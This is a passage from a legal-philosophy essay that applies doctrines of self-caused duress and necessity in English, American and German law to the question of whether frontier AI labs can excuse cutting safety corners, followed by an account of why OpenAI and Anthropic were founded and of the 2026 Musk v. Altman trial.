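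Hasan might have lost under either test. The trial judge's fourth question, about what Hasan knew and what was likely, is close to the Code's wording. Maryland's looser test of reasonable foreseeability is closer to the English position.

The English rule is simpler for juries and probably deters more people from joining gangs. But it is a worse measure of blame, because a man who took a foolish job loses the defence just as completely as a man who knowingly accepted a high risk of violence, even though the first made a much smaller mistake.

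### Founding a company is lawful

A critic of the AI labs might still apply the English rule by analogy. Under Hasan's test, it would be enough that Lab B's founders ought to have realised that competition might push them into taking dangerous shortcuts, even if they didn't. Whether they ought to have realised it depends on what people could know about AI when the lab began. They wouldn't need to have foreseen that Lab B would skip a safety test in particular.

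Lord Bingham wanted to discourage association with known criminals, whereas founding a company is lawful. Society loses very little if fewer people work for racketeers, but it may lose a great deal if fewer people start companies, because new companies bring competition and sometimes better products. A rule that treats all foreseeable pressure as the founder's fault would apply to anyone who opens a restaurant or an airline.

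The critic could cite Ali in reply, since Dyson held that the threatener's activity does not matter. If the rule can apply to threats from a man with no known criminal business, perhaps it can apply to pressure from a lawful company. But Dyson still required that violence be foreseeable, and nobody at Lab B has reason to fear violence when Lab A releases a model.

Lord Bingham's other reasons don't carry over well either. He thought juries would seldom believe that someone who mixed with known criminals had missed the danger. That is plausible for a man working with a drug dealer who has a reputation for violence, but founders entering a new industry may honestly misjudge how their competitors will react. He also described the defendant as someone who had surrendered his will to another person. Lab B's founders have not agreed to obey Lab A, and if they have surrendered control to anyone,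 it is to investors who can insist on a faster release.

Lab B would have difficulty pleading duress even before a court considered prior fault. The CPS illustrates the problem with the case of Cole, who robbed several building societies to repay a loan shark who had threatened him and his girlfriend with serious violence. Cole could not plead duress because the loan shark had demanded repayment but had not told him to rob anyone. Similarly, competition may require Lab B to find customers and money, but Lab A has not ordered it to skip a test.

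English law also recognises duress of circumstances, a defence that covers dangers where nobody orders the defendant to commit the crime. It overlaps with necessity and still requires a threat of death or serious injury. *Duress of circumstances?* (2005), a New Zealand blog post written the day after the judgment, notes that Lord Bingham distinguished threats made by people from dangers arising from circumstances. Market pressure comes from people's decisions, but it is neither a threat of violence nor a physical danger.

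Lab B could say that the danger is Lab A's unsafe model, which might kill people. Death is at least the kind of harm the defence requires, but Lab B would then have to show that skipping its own test was a reasonable and proportionate way to prevent those deaths. That is very close to the lesser-evil argument. The rule in Hasan concerns threats from the defendant's associates and was not designed for that claim.

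Critics can fairly answer that a lawful act can still be blameworthy. Legislatures may have been slow to regulate a dangerous industry, and founding a frontier AI lab could be far more harmful than driving for an escort agency. But critics would then have to show that founding the lab was wrong in itself. In the gang cases, judges could assume that the defendant had no good reason to be in the gang. Hasan's lawyer pointed out in the Court of Appeal that a barrister also chooses to associate with criminals, to defend them, and nobody thinks this should deprive him of a defence. Founders who entered the field to make AI safer would say that they resemble the barrister.

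Without the policy of deterring gang membership, there is little reason to prefer the House of Lords' rule to the one it overturned. If Lab B's founders expected pressure to release products early, they accepted that risk. It doesn't follow that they accepted the risk of being pushed into hiding a dangerous test result from a regulator, any more than the pickpocket accepted the risk of being forced into armed robbery. It is fairer to judge them by the Court of Appeal's rule, which requires a person to have foreseen pressure to commit an offence of similar seriousness.

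## How do German and other civil-law codes treat self-caused danger?

German courts usually deny the excuse of necessity to a person who was to blame for the danger he escaped, but can reduce his sentence. If he claims his act was justified, his earlier fault counts against him but does not bar the defence. Austria, Italy, Spain and the Netherlands also restrict necessity for people who got themselves into danger, but require different degrees of fault.

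In Germany and other civil-law countries, courts work from a code that the legislature has enacted. The finer points of German law come from professors' commentaries as much as from judgments.

### Two kinds of necessity

The German Criminal Code treats necessity as a justification in section 34 and as an excuse in section 35. Section 34 covers a present danger to any legal interest, including property, if the person cannot avert it otherwise and the interest he saves "substantially outweighs" the one he harms, in the English translation that juris hosts. Under section 35, the interest saved need not outweigh the one harmed, but the danger must be to life, limb or liberty, and must threaten the defendant, a relative or someone close to him. "Liberty" here means only freedom of movement, according to Hefendehl's University of Freiburg lecture notes, *Der verantwortungsausschließende Notstand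 und verwandte Fälle (Teil 1)* (2023).

German courts treat duress as a form of necessity that can excuse an act but not justify it. *Der Fall des Monats im Strafrecht* (Nienaber and Spies, 2024) discusses an August 2023 judgment of the Federal Court of Justice. In its slightly altered version of the facts, a man in a workers' hostel knelt on a housemate because another resident threatened to beat him if he refused. If duress justified the man's act, the housemate would have had no right to fight back. Some scholars would still allow a justification, at least where the threat is grave and the offence minor.

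### When the excuse fails

Under the second sentence of § 35(1), the excuse fails to the extent that the person "could be expected, under the circumstances, to accept the danger". The Code gives two examples of reasons to expect this: he caused the danger himself, or he has a special legal duty to face it, as a firefighter does.

Hefendehl gives the standard illustration of a man who recklessly sets out on a dangerous sailing trip without a life jacket. If the boat capsizes, he may not save himself by tearing off his companion's life jacket.

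German scholars agree that merely causing the danger is not enough for the rule to apply, according to *Übersicht*, a teaching outline by Kunovic, Wache and Degen (2025). The word "caused", read literally, would also cover a careful sailor who went out on a calm day and met a freak storm. Scholars disagree about what else the rule requires, which a worksheet from Universität Tübingen (2025) describes as a choice between an objective breach of duty and personal fault.

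The two readings differ over a sailor who ignores a storm warning because an undiagnosed illness has confused him. He breached a duty, since a careful sailor would have stayed ashore, but nobody could fairly blame him for it. He loses the excuse on the objective reading but keeps it on the fault reading. The fault reading fits an excuse better, since it would be odd for a blameless mistake to make him blameworthy for later taking the life jacket. A defender of the objective reading could answer that the companion shouldn't suffer for the mistake either.

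Hefendehl also says the sailor must have been able to foresee both the predicament and the need to save himself at someone else's expense. That partly answers Robinson's complaint that the Model Penal Code doesn't specify which step in the chain of events the fault must concern. This rule is also narrower than the one in Hasan, under which a defendant loses the duress defense if he should have foreseen compulsion of any kind.

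If the reckless sailor takes the life jacket for his daughter, he should lose the excuse under the code's wording, because he caused the danger. Hefendehl and most other scholars would let him keep it, because trying to put right his own mistake puts him under even more pressure and because his daughter should not suffer for it. Hefendehl concedes that such a rescuer acts from a wish to help, not from the prospect of an excuse. That also casts doubt on the fear that a driver who started a forest fire would let a town burn if he expected to lose his defence.

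### The reduced sentence

A person who loses the excuse because he caused the danger may still receive a lighter sentence. Under § 49(1), a court that grants the reduction replaces life imprisonment with a term of at least three years. For fixed prison terms, the court can impose no more than three-quarters of the usual maximum, and a five-year minimum falls to two years.

The reduction makes sense because the reckless sailor is as frightened of drowning as a careful one. Hefendehl explains the excuse partly by the pressure of this fear, which lowers a person's guilt, and partly by the value of what he saves, which lowers the wrong he does. Both factors are present even when he caused the danger. His recklessness is a reason not to acquit him, but he is still less culpable than someone who takes a drowning person's life jacket out of spite.

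droit-bilingue.ch's *Swiss Criminal Code* (1937) has a similar rule in article 18, without mentioning prior fault. A person who could reasonably have given up the endangered interest receives a reduced penalty, and one who could not escapes liability. The Swiss article also covers property and "other interests of high value", so it comes closer to commercial pressure than § 35 does.

The German reduction is not available to people with a special legal duty to face the danger. The law treats a firefighter who did nothing to start the fire more harshly than a reckless sailor because firefighters chose the job knowing that it was dangerous, and other people rely on them. Hefendehl limits their duty to the typical risks of the work and says that nobody has to accept certain or very probable death.

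A person can be fully excused for an act and still be criminally responsible for failing to prevent its consequences. The man in the hostel went out to buy alcohol, came back to find his housemate badly injured and did nothing. The Federal Court of Justice held that an excused act is still unlawful and can create a duty to avert the harm that follows from it. The lower court should therefore have considered attempted manslaughter by omission as well as the lesser offence of failing to give aid.

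The judges also doubted that he deserved the excuse. The more serious the harm, the harder a person must look for alternatives, but the lower court had not asked whether he thought of getting help from another housemate or threatening to call the police. The judges sent the case back for a new trial.

### Why § 34 has no such exclusion

In 1885 the jurist Karl Binding wrote that whoever puts himself in danger perishes in it. Hefendehl (2023) writes in *Der rechtfertigende Notstand und verwandte Fälle (Teil 1)* that German lawyers have since abandoned that view for § 34. Heinrich (2025) likewise treats a person's own fault as irrelevant to whether a danger exists.

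This is because § 34 compares the interest saved with the interest harmed, and the interest saved often belongs to people who did nothing wrong. If a man starts a forest fire and then tries to save a town from it, the town's interest counts as much as it would if someone else had started the fire.

Fault still counts when interests are weighed under § 34. Hefendehl discusses a driver who accepted the risk of causing an accident and then illegally left the scene to escape a beating. Courts have found a justification in similar cases, but Hefendehl would deny it to this driver. She had anticipated both the danger and her illegal escape, so her safety no longer clearly outweighs the other party's interest in establishing what happened. Universität Trier's *Übersicht rechtfertigender Notstand* is stricter. § 34 also requires the act to be an adequate means, and the overview lists blameworthy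 causing of the danger among the reasons why it may not be.

### Blaming the earlier act

Some German scholars would keep the justification but punish the person for his earlier conduct. They call this *actio illicita in causa*, an act that is unlawful in its cause. Breuer (2008) surveys the theory as it applies to provoked self-defence. Suppose a man provokes another into attacking him and then injures the attacker while defending himself. Under the theory, the injury is justified when he inflicts it, but he is liable for having caused it through the provocation. His offence is intentional or negligent depending on his state of mind when he provoked the attack. Küper (1983) discusses the theory in a book on necessity, *Der "verschuldete" rechtfertigende Notstand*.

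Most German scholars reject it. Their main objection is that the same injury would be both lawful, as self-defence, and unlawful, as the result of the provocation. One supporter, Bertel, replied that the law can consistently condemn starting a conflict and approve of resolving it. That reply seems right, and it also fits the case of the man with the faulty muffler.

Other objections are harder to answer. The theory stretches offences a long way, since a taunt could count as a killing. It would also make a failed provocation an attempted crime. And the attacker chose to attack, so it is doubtful that his decision is the provoker's doing. If Lab A chose to hurry when Lab B appeared, Lab B can likewise say that the choice was Lab A's.

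The Federal Court of Justice has repeatedly rejected the theory by name. In 2000, however, it upheld liability for negligent homicide even though the fatal shot was fired in self-defence, because one of the defendants had unlawfully created the danger of a deadly confrontation. Breuer considers that the court in effect applied the theory without naming it, though he doubts that the judges intended to break with their earlier decisions in this way.

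### How much fault is enough?

The codes differ most in the kind of fault that triggers their restrictions. The last column of this table assumes that competitive pressure can count as a danger. Such pressure would not count under § 35, or under the Italian article, which requires a danger of serious harm to a person.

| Country | What counts against the person | What it would mean for Lab B |
|---|---|---|
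| Germany, § 35(1) | Causing the danger through a breach of duty or, on the other reading, personal fault | It loses the excuse if its founders carelessly exposed it to pressure they could have foreseen, but its penalty may be lower |
| Austria, § 10(2) | Knowingly exposing oneself to the danger without a reason that the law recognises | It loses the excuse only if its founders knew of the pressure and had no such reason to enter |
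| Italy, art. 54 | Voluntarily causing the danger | It loses the defence if its founders wanted a race; if they only foresaw one, the wording is unclear |
| Spain, art. 20.5 | Intentionally provoking the situation | It keeps the defence unless its founders set out to create the emergency |
| Netherlands, *culpa in causa* | Blameworthy conduct that led to the situation | The result depends on how blameworthy the entry was |

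Harlander & Partner's *Exculpatory Necessity*, a law firm's summary of the Austrian rule, says that people who deliberately put themselves in danger lose the excuse unless they had a legally recognised reason. This exception protects someone who enters a burning house to save a child, and it would also protect the hostage's relative in Robinson's example. Lab B's founders would say that starting a lawful business is a recognised reason too. If so, the Austrian rule would hardly ever deny a company the excuse. A critic would have to argue that the freedom to start a business doesn't include the freedom to expose other people to the worst pressures of that business.

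The gap in the Spanish rule is the opposite of the one in § 3.02(2) of the Model Penal Code. In Spain, an arsonist who lights a forest fire to have a reason to burn the field loses the defence, while a man who starts the fire by ignoring his faulty muffler keeps it. The rule is too lenient for AI labs, because hardly any founder wants an emergency. The more realistic complaint is that founders saw the danger of a race and entered anyway.

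Italy's phrase "voluntarily caused" could refer to a danger the person wanted or to one that resulted from something he chose to do. Nearly every founding is voluntary in the second sense, so that reading would cover even founders who had no idea what would follow. The Dutch Criminal Code's article on necessity doesn't mention prior fault, which is instead covered by the unwritten doctrine of *culpa in causa*, or fault in the cause. Because the doctrine is unwritten, judges can consider how serious the earlier fault was, but the outcome is harder to predict.

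### What can a lab be expected to endure?

Section 35 wouldn't excuse Lab B even if its founders were blameless, because losing customers is not a danger to life, limb or liberty. Its test of reasonable expectation is still useful by analogy for deciding what a lab should put up with before it endangers others. Most companies have to put up with lost sales and disappointed investors, whether or not they caused the competition.

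The answer also depends on what the lab would do to avoid the loss. Hefendehl notes that a person must accept a danger if averting it would do far more harm to others. A lab would have to accept bankruptcy if it could avoid it only by releasing a model that might kill many people. Prior fault would matter mainly in less extreme cases, where one might forgive a blameless company for cutting a corner but expect a company that recklessly entered the race to take the loss.

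In those cases a reduced penalty is fairer than the complete loss of the excuse under Hasan. If Lab B skipped the test under heavy pressure, it is less to blame than a company that skipped one out of laziness, even if Lab B helped to create the pressure. Lab B has a weaker excuse if it won staff and public trust by promising to resist such pressure when others wouldn't. It would then resemble the firefighter, although a promise is not the legal duty that German law requires.

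The lesser-evil plea belongs under § 34, where Lab B faces different obstacles. One is that German courts refuse to weigh lives against lives. Hefendehl describes doctors in Nazi Germany who helped kill some of their patients because the regime would otherwise have replaced the doctors with men who would have killed every patient. Some scholars think this was justified, since the law cannot forbid someone to reduce an evil he can't prevent, but most disagree.

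The doctors' argument has the same structure as the labs' claim that someone worse would take their place, and the doctors had not started the killing programme. But they knowingly took part in killing people, whereas Lab B runs a risk. German law allows people to weigh one risk against another, as when a driver breaks the speed limit to get a badly injured person to hospital. Lab B could compare itself to that driver only if the risk it runs is much smaller than the one it prevents.

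Lab B must also show that it had no other way to avert the danger, such as asking the authorities for help. In one case Hefendehl discusses, animal-rights activists broke into a farm to film violations of welfare rules. The courts accepted their plea because complaining to the authorities would have been hopeless, but required anyone making this claim to prove it for the particular case. A lab that asked for regulation and was refused could argue this more convincingly than one that had lobbied against regulation.

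Even if Lab B was right to skip the test, it might still have to pay for any resulting harm. Section 228 of the German Civil Code, as LawEuro (2021) reproduces it, lets a person destroy someone else's property to ward off a danger that the property poses. If he caused the danger, the act is still lawful, but he owes the owner damages.

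## Does prior fault cancel a defence or count as a separate wrong?

American law usually cancels the defence when the person was at fault for creating the predicament, an approach called forfeiture. Some leading theorists would instead keep the defence for the later act and treat causing the conditions as a separate wrong, judged by what the person intended or knew when they caused them. German civil law applies a similar idea in its rule on damages for self-caused dangers.

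### The man who wants to burn a field

Robinson tests the two approaches on a man who wants to burn his enemy's field without going to prison for it. The man starts a forest fire that threatens a town, so that burning the field as a firebreak becomes the lesser evil. He then burns the field, saves the town and pleads necessity when charged with arson.

Hardly anyone thinks the schemer should go free. Forfeiture secures a conviction by taking away his defence, but Robinson thinks it has bad side effects. It discourages him from saving the town, as it would the driver with the faulty muffler. If his act is unjustified, the owner of the field may lawfully stop him, even if the owner cares more about his crop than about the townspeople. If an innocent neighbour helps, the neighbour is justified and the schemer isn't, although they are doing the same thing.

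Robinson would convict the man for what he did when he lit the forest fire. He had no justification then, and he intended the field to burn. He is therefore guilty of intentionally destroying the field as well as the forest, although burning the field was the right thing to do by the time he did it. He is just as guilty if firefighters burn the field before he gets there. Forfeiture would not make him liable for the field in that case, because he has committed no later act that needs a defence.

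Robinson argues that the comparison of good and harm should start before the forest fire, when both the forest and the field were safe. He is responding to the possible objection that burning the field did more good than harm, so the man is guilty of attempted destruction at most.

The same method assigns less serious liability for lesser faults. If the man lit a campfire knowing that it might spread and force somebody to burn the field, he destroyed the field recklessly. If he didn't know but should have, he destroyed it negligently. If no reasonable person would have expected it, he is guilty only of any offence he committed by lighting the campfire. This method requires a court to ask what he knew or should have known about the later harm, whereas the Model Penal Code leaves it unclear which event in the sequence his fault must concern.

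### Hypnosis, seizures and threats

Robinson treats excuses the same way. Suppose a man pays a hypnotist to make him kill his wife. He has an excuse for the killing itself, because he cannot control what he does under hypnosis. But he went to the hypnotist intending her death, and that makes him a murderer. An epileptic who skips his medicine and hits two people during a seizure in a lift is guilty of reckless assault if he knew that skipping it might lead to injuries.

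A person who loses control of his body through his own fault has no more control than someone who loses it blamelessly. Robinson argues that convicting him for what he does in that state punishes conduct that society has already decided he could not help.

This argument works well for hypnosis and seizures but less well for duress. A man with a gun to his head can still refuse, and whether we can fairly expect him to may depend on how he got into that situation, as German courts assume. So forfeiture makes more sense for duress than for seizures.

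There is some precedent for keeping the defence and punishing the earlier fault. In *David v. Larochelle*, a 1936 Massachusetts civil case that Robinson cites, a sheriff left the name and the time of the hearing out of a man's summons, then arrested him for failing to appear. The court held that the arrest was lawful but that the sheriff was liable for the damage his carelessness caused.

### Alice and the dam

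The law professor Larry Alexander argues in *Causing the Conditions of One's Defense* (2011) that the subject raises "no theoretical problems". In his main example, Alice hates Ben and wants to flood his farm. She blows up a dam while standing next to a valve that can divert the river onto the farm. The water will flood a town and kill people unless she turns the valve, so she turns it.

Turning the valve was the right thing to do, and Alice arguably had a legal duty to do it, since she had put the town in danger. She is still guilty, because she blew up the dam to flood the farm. Alexander sees no contradiction, because a person can be culpable at one time and blameless later, and turning the valve doesn't change what Alice intended when she set off the dynamite.

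Alexander says the same about duress. In one example, Frank wants to kill Frida but fears being convicted. The Mob also wants her dead but can't get into her house, whereas Frida trusts Frank and will let him in. Frank goes to the Mob's headquarters hoping the gangsters will threaten to kill him unless he kills her. They do, and he kills her. Alexander would excuse the killing taken by itself and convict Frank of murder for going to the headquarters.

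Alexander goes further than Robinson in thinking that results make no difference to culpability. In his view, a driver who hasn't taken his medicine and knows he may have a seizure is equally culpable whether he kills someone or gets home safely. Most legal systems, however, punish the driver more severely if somebody dies.

Alice and Frank are easy cases because readers know what they planned. In real cases a court has to work out what someone knew years before the harm, and Robinson admits that his proposal raises difficult questions of proof. Anyone who applies it to an AI lab will need evidence of what the founders believed when they started the company.

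### Joe drives Jane to hospital

In *Culpability in Creating the Choice of Evils*, the law professor DeGirolami (2009) defends forfeiture with an example adapted from a case he argued as a prosecutor. Joe and Jane come home after a night of drinking, and Jane ends up with a serious head wound. She says that Joe had often chased her with sharp objects to scare her, and that this time he stabbed her with a broken bottle. He says he bumped into her by accident and she hit her head on a table. He couldn't find a phone, and a neighbour was no help, so he drove her to hospital while drunk. He pleads necessity to the charge of drunk driving.

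In DeGirolami's view, to call an act justified is to approve of it, and people have to deserve that approval. Joe may deserve it if he only bumped into Jane, but not if he stabbed her. If Fred, a drunk friend, had arrived after the stabbing and driven her to hospital, he would have a better claim to the defence than Joe. DeGirolami therefore accepts that one person can be justified and another not when both do the same thing, a result Robinson finds absurd.

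DeGirolami also accuses Robinson of inconsistency. He sees no reason to single out the schemer for punishment if saving a town is always justified, whatever the rescuer was thinking. But this misses the point of Robinson's proposal, which is to punish the schemer for lighting the forest fire, not for saving the town.

The argument about approval is better, since few people would praise Joe for the drive if he had stabbed Jane. But refusing to praise him for the drive is different from convicting him for it. Nobody thinks he should have left her to bleed, and a court can condemn the stabbing by convicting him of assault.

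DeGirolami's rule applies only if the person purposely, knowingly or recklessly committed a crime that directly caused the emergency, so no one would lose the defence through ordinary carelessness. Even then, he can raise the defence if he has some evidence that the evil he avoided "clearly and substantially outweighed" the one he chose. The prosecution must then prove beyond reasonable doubt that he was not justified. DeGirolami thinks it possible, and perhaps probable, that a jury would accept Joe's defence on this ground even if he had stabbed Jane.

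That exception brings the rule a good deal closer to Robinson's proposal, because a town is worth far more than a field. The rule would mostly affect cases where the two harms are more evenly matched. But it is harsher than his proposal in one respect, because the person need not have foreseen the emergency. A man who stabs his wife can lose the defence to drunk driving even if it never occurred to him that he might have to drive her anywhere.

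DeGirolami would apply similar reasoning to duress. A man who joins a terrorist group and is later threatened for trying to refuse an order may be as frightened as anyone else would be, but he loses the excuse because he doesn't deserve it.

### Christopher's objections

Christopher (2011) criticises both approaches in *Permissible Parts in Impermissible Wholes & Impermissible Parts in Permissible Wholes*. He doubts that letting the schemer keep his defence would do much to encourage him to save the town, because the schemer already has a strong reason to burn the field. If the town burns, he will face thousands of homicide charges.

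That reply doesn't carry over well to AI labs. If Lab A releases a dangerous model and people die, prosecutors are unlikely to charge Lab B with the deaths. Suppose Lab B could prevent the disaster only by skipping its own safety test and releasing a defensive system sooner. If it knew it would have no defence for skipping the test, its safest course legally would be to do nothing.

Christopher's objection about self-defence is more serious. A points a fake gun at B so that B will draw a real one, and then A shoots B. If A keeps the justification of self-defence, a passer-by who knows the whole story and can intervene only by shooting one of them has to side with A, even though A will be guilty of murder. Christopher concludes that forfeiture gives the better answer here, although Robinson's approach is better for the forest fire.

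Alexander avoids this problem by arguing, in a similar case, that the trickster's final act is at most excused, because the person she shoots is an innocent victim of her trick. Since nobody has to help with an excused act, the passer-by can side with the victim. This seems correct, but it means that one can't grant every contrived defence and turn to the earlier act without first deciding whether the later act was right or merely excusable.

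The law professors Claire Finkelstein and Leo Katz defend forfeiture by arguing that a person's overall plan determines whether each part of it is permissible. Christopher attacks this argument too. He imagines a man who tells a thief, "I will kill you if you steal my property." The man expects the warning to work, but he also hopes it will provoke the thief into attacking him and so let him kill the thief in self-defence. Finkelstein and Katz's principle would allow the killing as part of a plan to deter theft but forbid it as part of a plan to contrive a defence, so it gives no clear answer when the man has both aims. The founding of an AI lab could raise the same difficulty if the founders wanted both to make AI safer and to get rich.

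Christopher also finds no satisfactory reason to treat people who contrive a defence differently from people who avoid committing a crime at all. Someone who contrives to kill an enemy in self-defence is guilty of homicide, but someone who gives an enemy a plane ticket, hoping that the plane will crash, is probably not guilty even if it does. Both were looking for a way to cause a death without punishment. A lab could similarly avoid committing an offence, and so not need a defence, by moving its work to a country that requires no safety tests.

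### Tracing blame back to an earlier choice

Philosophers use the word "tracing" for the idea that blame for a later act can derive from an earlier choice. A driver who is too drunk to brake in time is to blame for the crash because he chose to drink when he knew he would be driving.

The philosopher Manuel Vargas has objected that people often could not have foreseen the outcome when they made the earlier choice. Suppose a teenager adopts a sneering manner to impress his classmates. Twenty years later the habit is so ingrained that he humiliates a junior colleague without noticing. Most people would blame him, but he could hardly have foreseen this at school. Either he is not to blame, or the blame comes from something other than his choice as a teenager.

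The objection has little effect on Robinson's proposal, which already requires at least negligence about the later offence. But it is a problem for anyone who wants to trace every shortcut an AI lab takes back to its founding. If the founders could not have foreseen the pressure, the critic has to find a later choice, made when the danger was clearer. Accepting money from investors who expected rapid releases might be one.

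Tracing is also less useful when the person still had some control at the time of the act. Lab B's managers are conscious when they decide to skip a safety test, so we can blame them directly for that decision if the pressure is not overwhelming.

### What each approach means for Lab B

Under forfeiture, if founding Lab B was culpable, the lab has no defence for skipping the test, whether it pleads that skipping it was the lesser evil or that no company could have resisted the pressure.

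This is a strange result if skipping the test was the lesser evil. Lab B would be wrong to skip it, even though a blameless Lab C in the same position would be right to. Lab B's engineers would also be assisting an unjustified act by helping to prevent a disaster.

Under liability for causing the conditions, skipping the test may have been the right thing to do, but the founders could still be charged with recklessly bringing about that dangerous act by founding Lab B. Robinson would not treat this as a new crime of starting a company. To prove the charge, a critic must show that when they founded Lab B, they were aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk that it would end up taking steps like this one. It isn't enough that the danger looks obvious now.

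Robinson thinks a person can be liable for the results of a lawful act, so the founders could not settle the matter by replying that starting a company is lawful. In one of his examples, a man writes to a violent acquaintance, falsely claiming to have the acquaintance's stolen watch. He hopes that the acquaintance will attack him and that he can then kill him in self-defence. Sending the letter is not a crime in itself, but Robinson would hold the man liable for murder, or at least attempted murder, because of his purpose.

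Few founders have a purpose like that, and another of his examples is closer to Lab B. A skilled mechanic knows that her car's accelerator might jam, but she expects no emergencies on a straight, open road. It jams, and she cannot avoid hitting and killing four children who are crossing. She was at least negligent, and perhaps reckless, when she set out. Driving is as lawful as founding a company, but she is to blame because she knew about the defect. Lab B's founders would be in a similar position if they knew that their investors could overrule the safety team and went ahead anyway.

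DeGirolami's version of forfeiture would probably not apply to Lab B, because it requires an earlier crime. DeGirolami doesn't count Joe's drinking against Joe, partly because getting drunk is not criminal. To use this argument against Lab B, a critic would have to claim that founding a lab recklessly, though legal, is as wrong as a crime.

The founders can also defend the founding itself, because Robinson would allow a full defence to someone who was forced by another person to light the forest fire, or who had a good enough reason to create the danger.

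Neither approach is always harsher on the lab. In the table, "forfeiture" means losing the defence completely, and "liability for causing the conditions" follows Robinson except where the table names Alexander.

| Facts | Forfeiture | Liability for causing the conditions | Harsher approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| The founders wanted a race that would force labs to skip tests | Lab B answers for skipping its own test | The founders answer for intentionally causing that act, and similar acts they meant to force on other labs | Liability for causing the conditions |
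| The founders knew of the risk and had no good enough reason to take it | Lab B has no defence, even for deliberate wrongs | The founders answer only for recklessness | Forfeiture |
| The founders missed a risk they should have noticed | Under a rule like the one in Hasan, Lab B has no defence | The founders answer for negligence at most | Forfeiture |
| The founders were reckless, but Lab B never skips a test | Lab B has nothing to answer for | On Alexander's view, the founders are as culpable as if it had | Liability for causing the conditions |
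| The founders were reckless, and Lab B's plea fails for other reasons | Lab B answers for skipping the test | Lab B answers for skipping the test, and the founders answer for recklessness | Liability for causing the conditions |

The last row may be the most realistic, because either plea is hard for the labs to establish. If both pleas fail, the labs have no defence to forfeit, so a critic who wants to hold the founding against them has to treat it as a separate wrong.

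Different people can also be to blame under the two approaches. Under forfeiture, the company and whoever was running it when it skipped the test lose the defence. Under liability for causing the conditions, a founder who acted recklessly and then left is still liable for founding the company, while a manager who arrived later and made the best choice available may have done nothing wrong.

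## Why were the leading AI labs founded, and was entering justified?

OpenAI's founders wanted a rival to Google, and Anthropic's founders wanted to do safety research on the most powerful models. Both groups said their lab would make AI less dangerous. If they had good reason to expect that, founding the lab was not reckless, and critics cannot treat it as a prior fault that weakens the lab's excuse for racing later. The founders' emails and essays suggest many of them were sincere, but contain much less evidence that anyone worked out whether another lab would help.

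### OpenAI and its rival

DeepMind, the oldest of these labs, began in 2010 and has belonged to Google since 2014, according to Tom's Hardware. Its founders had no comparable leading lab to race against, so they would have to justify entering on other grounds, such as the scientific value of the work.

OpenAI's founders had Google in mind as a rival. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX. Altman thought it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and wrote that if it was going to happen anyway, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduces the email.

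In June Altman described the mission as creating "the first general AI" and using it to empower individuals, with safety as "a first-class requirement". He also had a letter about regulation but proposed to hold it back until the lab was under way. By November he was planning bylaws that would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity. So the founders intended both to build general AI first and to restrain themselves.

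The launch announcement of 11 December was gentler in tone and introduced OpenAI as a nonprofit that would try to benefit humanity without needing to make money (OpenAI, 2015). Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, reproduced the text that day with a promise to spread AI as broadly "as is possible safely". The version on OpenAI's website omits "safely", which is a small reason to prefer copies made at the time.

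Competition for staff began at once. On launch day Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind would make OpenAI's recruits "massive counteroffers", and proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Greg Brockman, another founder, later wrote that OpenAI raised salaries by $100,000 the next day. By February 2016 Musk wanted the company to have "a high sense of urgency" and wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress".

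The founders had motives besides rivalry. Musk wrote in April 2016 that they had created OpenAI so that no single company or person would control AI. Altman's first email promised researchers start-up-style pay if the project worked. In September 2017, during talks about turning the lab into a business, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, a former Google researcher, admitted that they had let the prospect of financial return "drive our decisions".

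These emails are better evidence than later interviews because the founders wrote them privately, before they knew how things would turn out. But the parties to a lawsuit chose which ones to publish. OpenAI published Brockman's January 2018 assurance that it was "not willing to destroy the world" in a close race on its own blog, while Altman's email about Google comes from the court file.

### What the trial added

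Musk sued Altman and Brockman, accusing them of stealing a charity by turning OpenAI, then a nonprofit, into a moneymaking company. He had given the nonprofit $38 million in its early years. The trial opened in Oakland, California, on 27 April 2026, with Musk as the first witness.

Gold, Delouya and Maruf reported in *Takeaways from day 1 of the Elon Musk and Sam Altman trial* (2026) that Musk traced the idea for OpenAI to a quarrel with Google's co-founder Larry Page, who had called him a "speciesist" for caring more about humans than about AI. Musk said he had wanted a nonprofit that would publish its code for anyone to use, as "some sort of counterpoint" to Google. He was recalling events from a decade earlier, and he now owns a competing lab. The emails from 2015 and 2016 support his claim that he feared Google's dominance, but not the story about Page.

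The jury also saw OpenAI's 2015 founding charter, which declared that the lab was "not organised for the private gain of any person", according to Mint's *Elon Musk vs Sam Altman Day 2*.

William Savitt, OpenAI's lawyer, told the jury that Musk had himself pushed for a for-profit company, left when he couldn't have total control of it, and sued to hobble a competitor. The emails partly support this account. In September 2017 Musk wrote that he "would unequivocally have initial control of the company", although he added that this would change quickly.

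On 18 May the jury found that Musk had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict and dismissed his claims, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud* (2026). An antitrust claim remained open, according to SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026), and Musk said he would appeal. Because the verdict was about timing, it doesn't settle whether OpenAI's leaders betrayed its original purpose. It bears even less on whether they were reckless to found it, since the judge had kept the dangers of AI out of the trial as far as she could.

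When Musk's lawyers wanted to question an expert about human extinction, the judge replied that it was "ironic" for Musk to be creating a company in the same field despite these risks, according to The Indian Express' *Elon Musk says OpenAI abandoned ‘charity’ mission*. Her remark was a comment on his consistency, not a ruling, but it is very close to the complaint of prior fault.

### Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence

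Seven former leaders of OpenAI formed Anthropic in 2021. Musk says they left because they lost trust in Altman's leadership, according to The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026). His account is second-hand, since he left OpenAI's board in 2018, and he has his own dispute with Altman.

Anthropic gave its reasons at length in *Core views on AI safety* (2023), two years after it was founded. It said "a major reason" for the company's existence was that safety researchers need to work on frontier models. It argued that the most serious problems may appear only in systems close to human ability, that some safety techniques work only on large models, and that researchers need to see how their methods change as models grow. It added that if large models turn out to be very dangerous, researchers will need large models to prove it.

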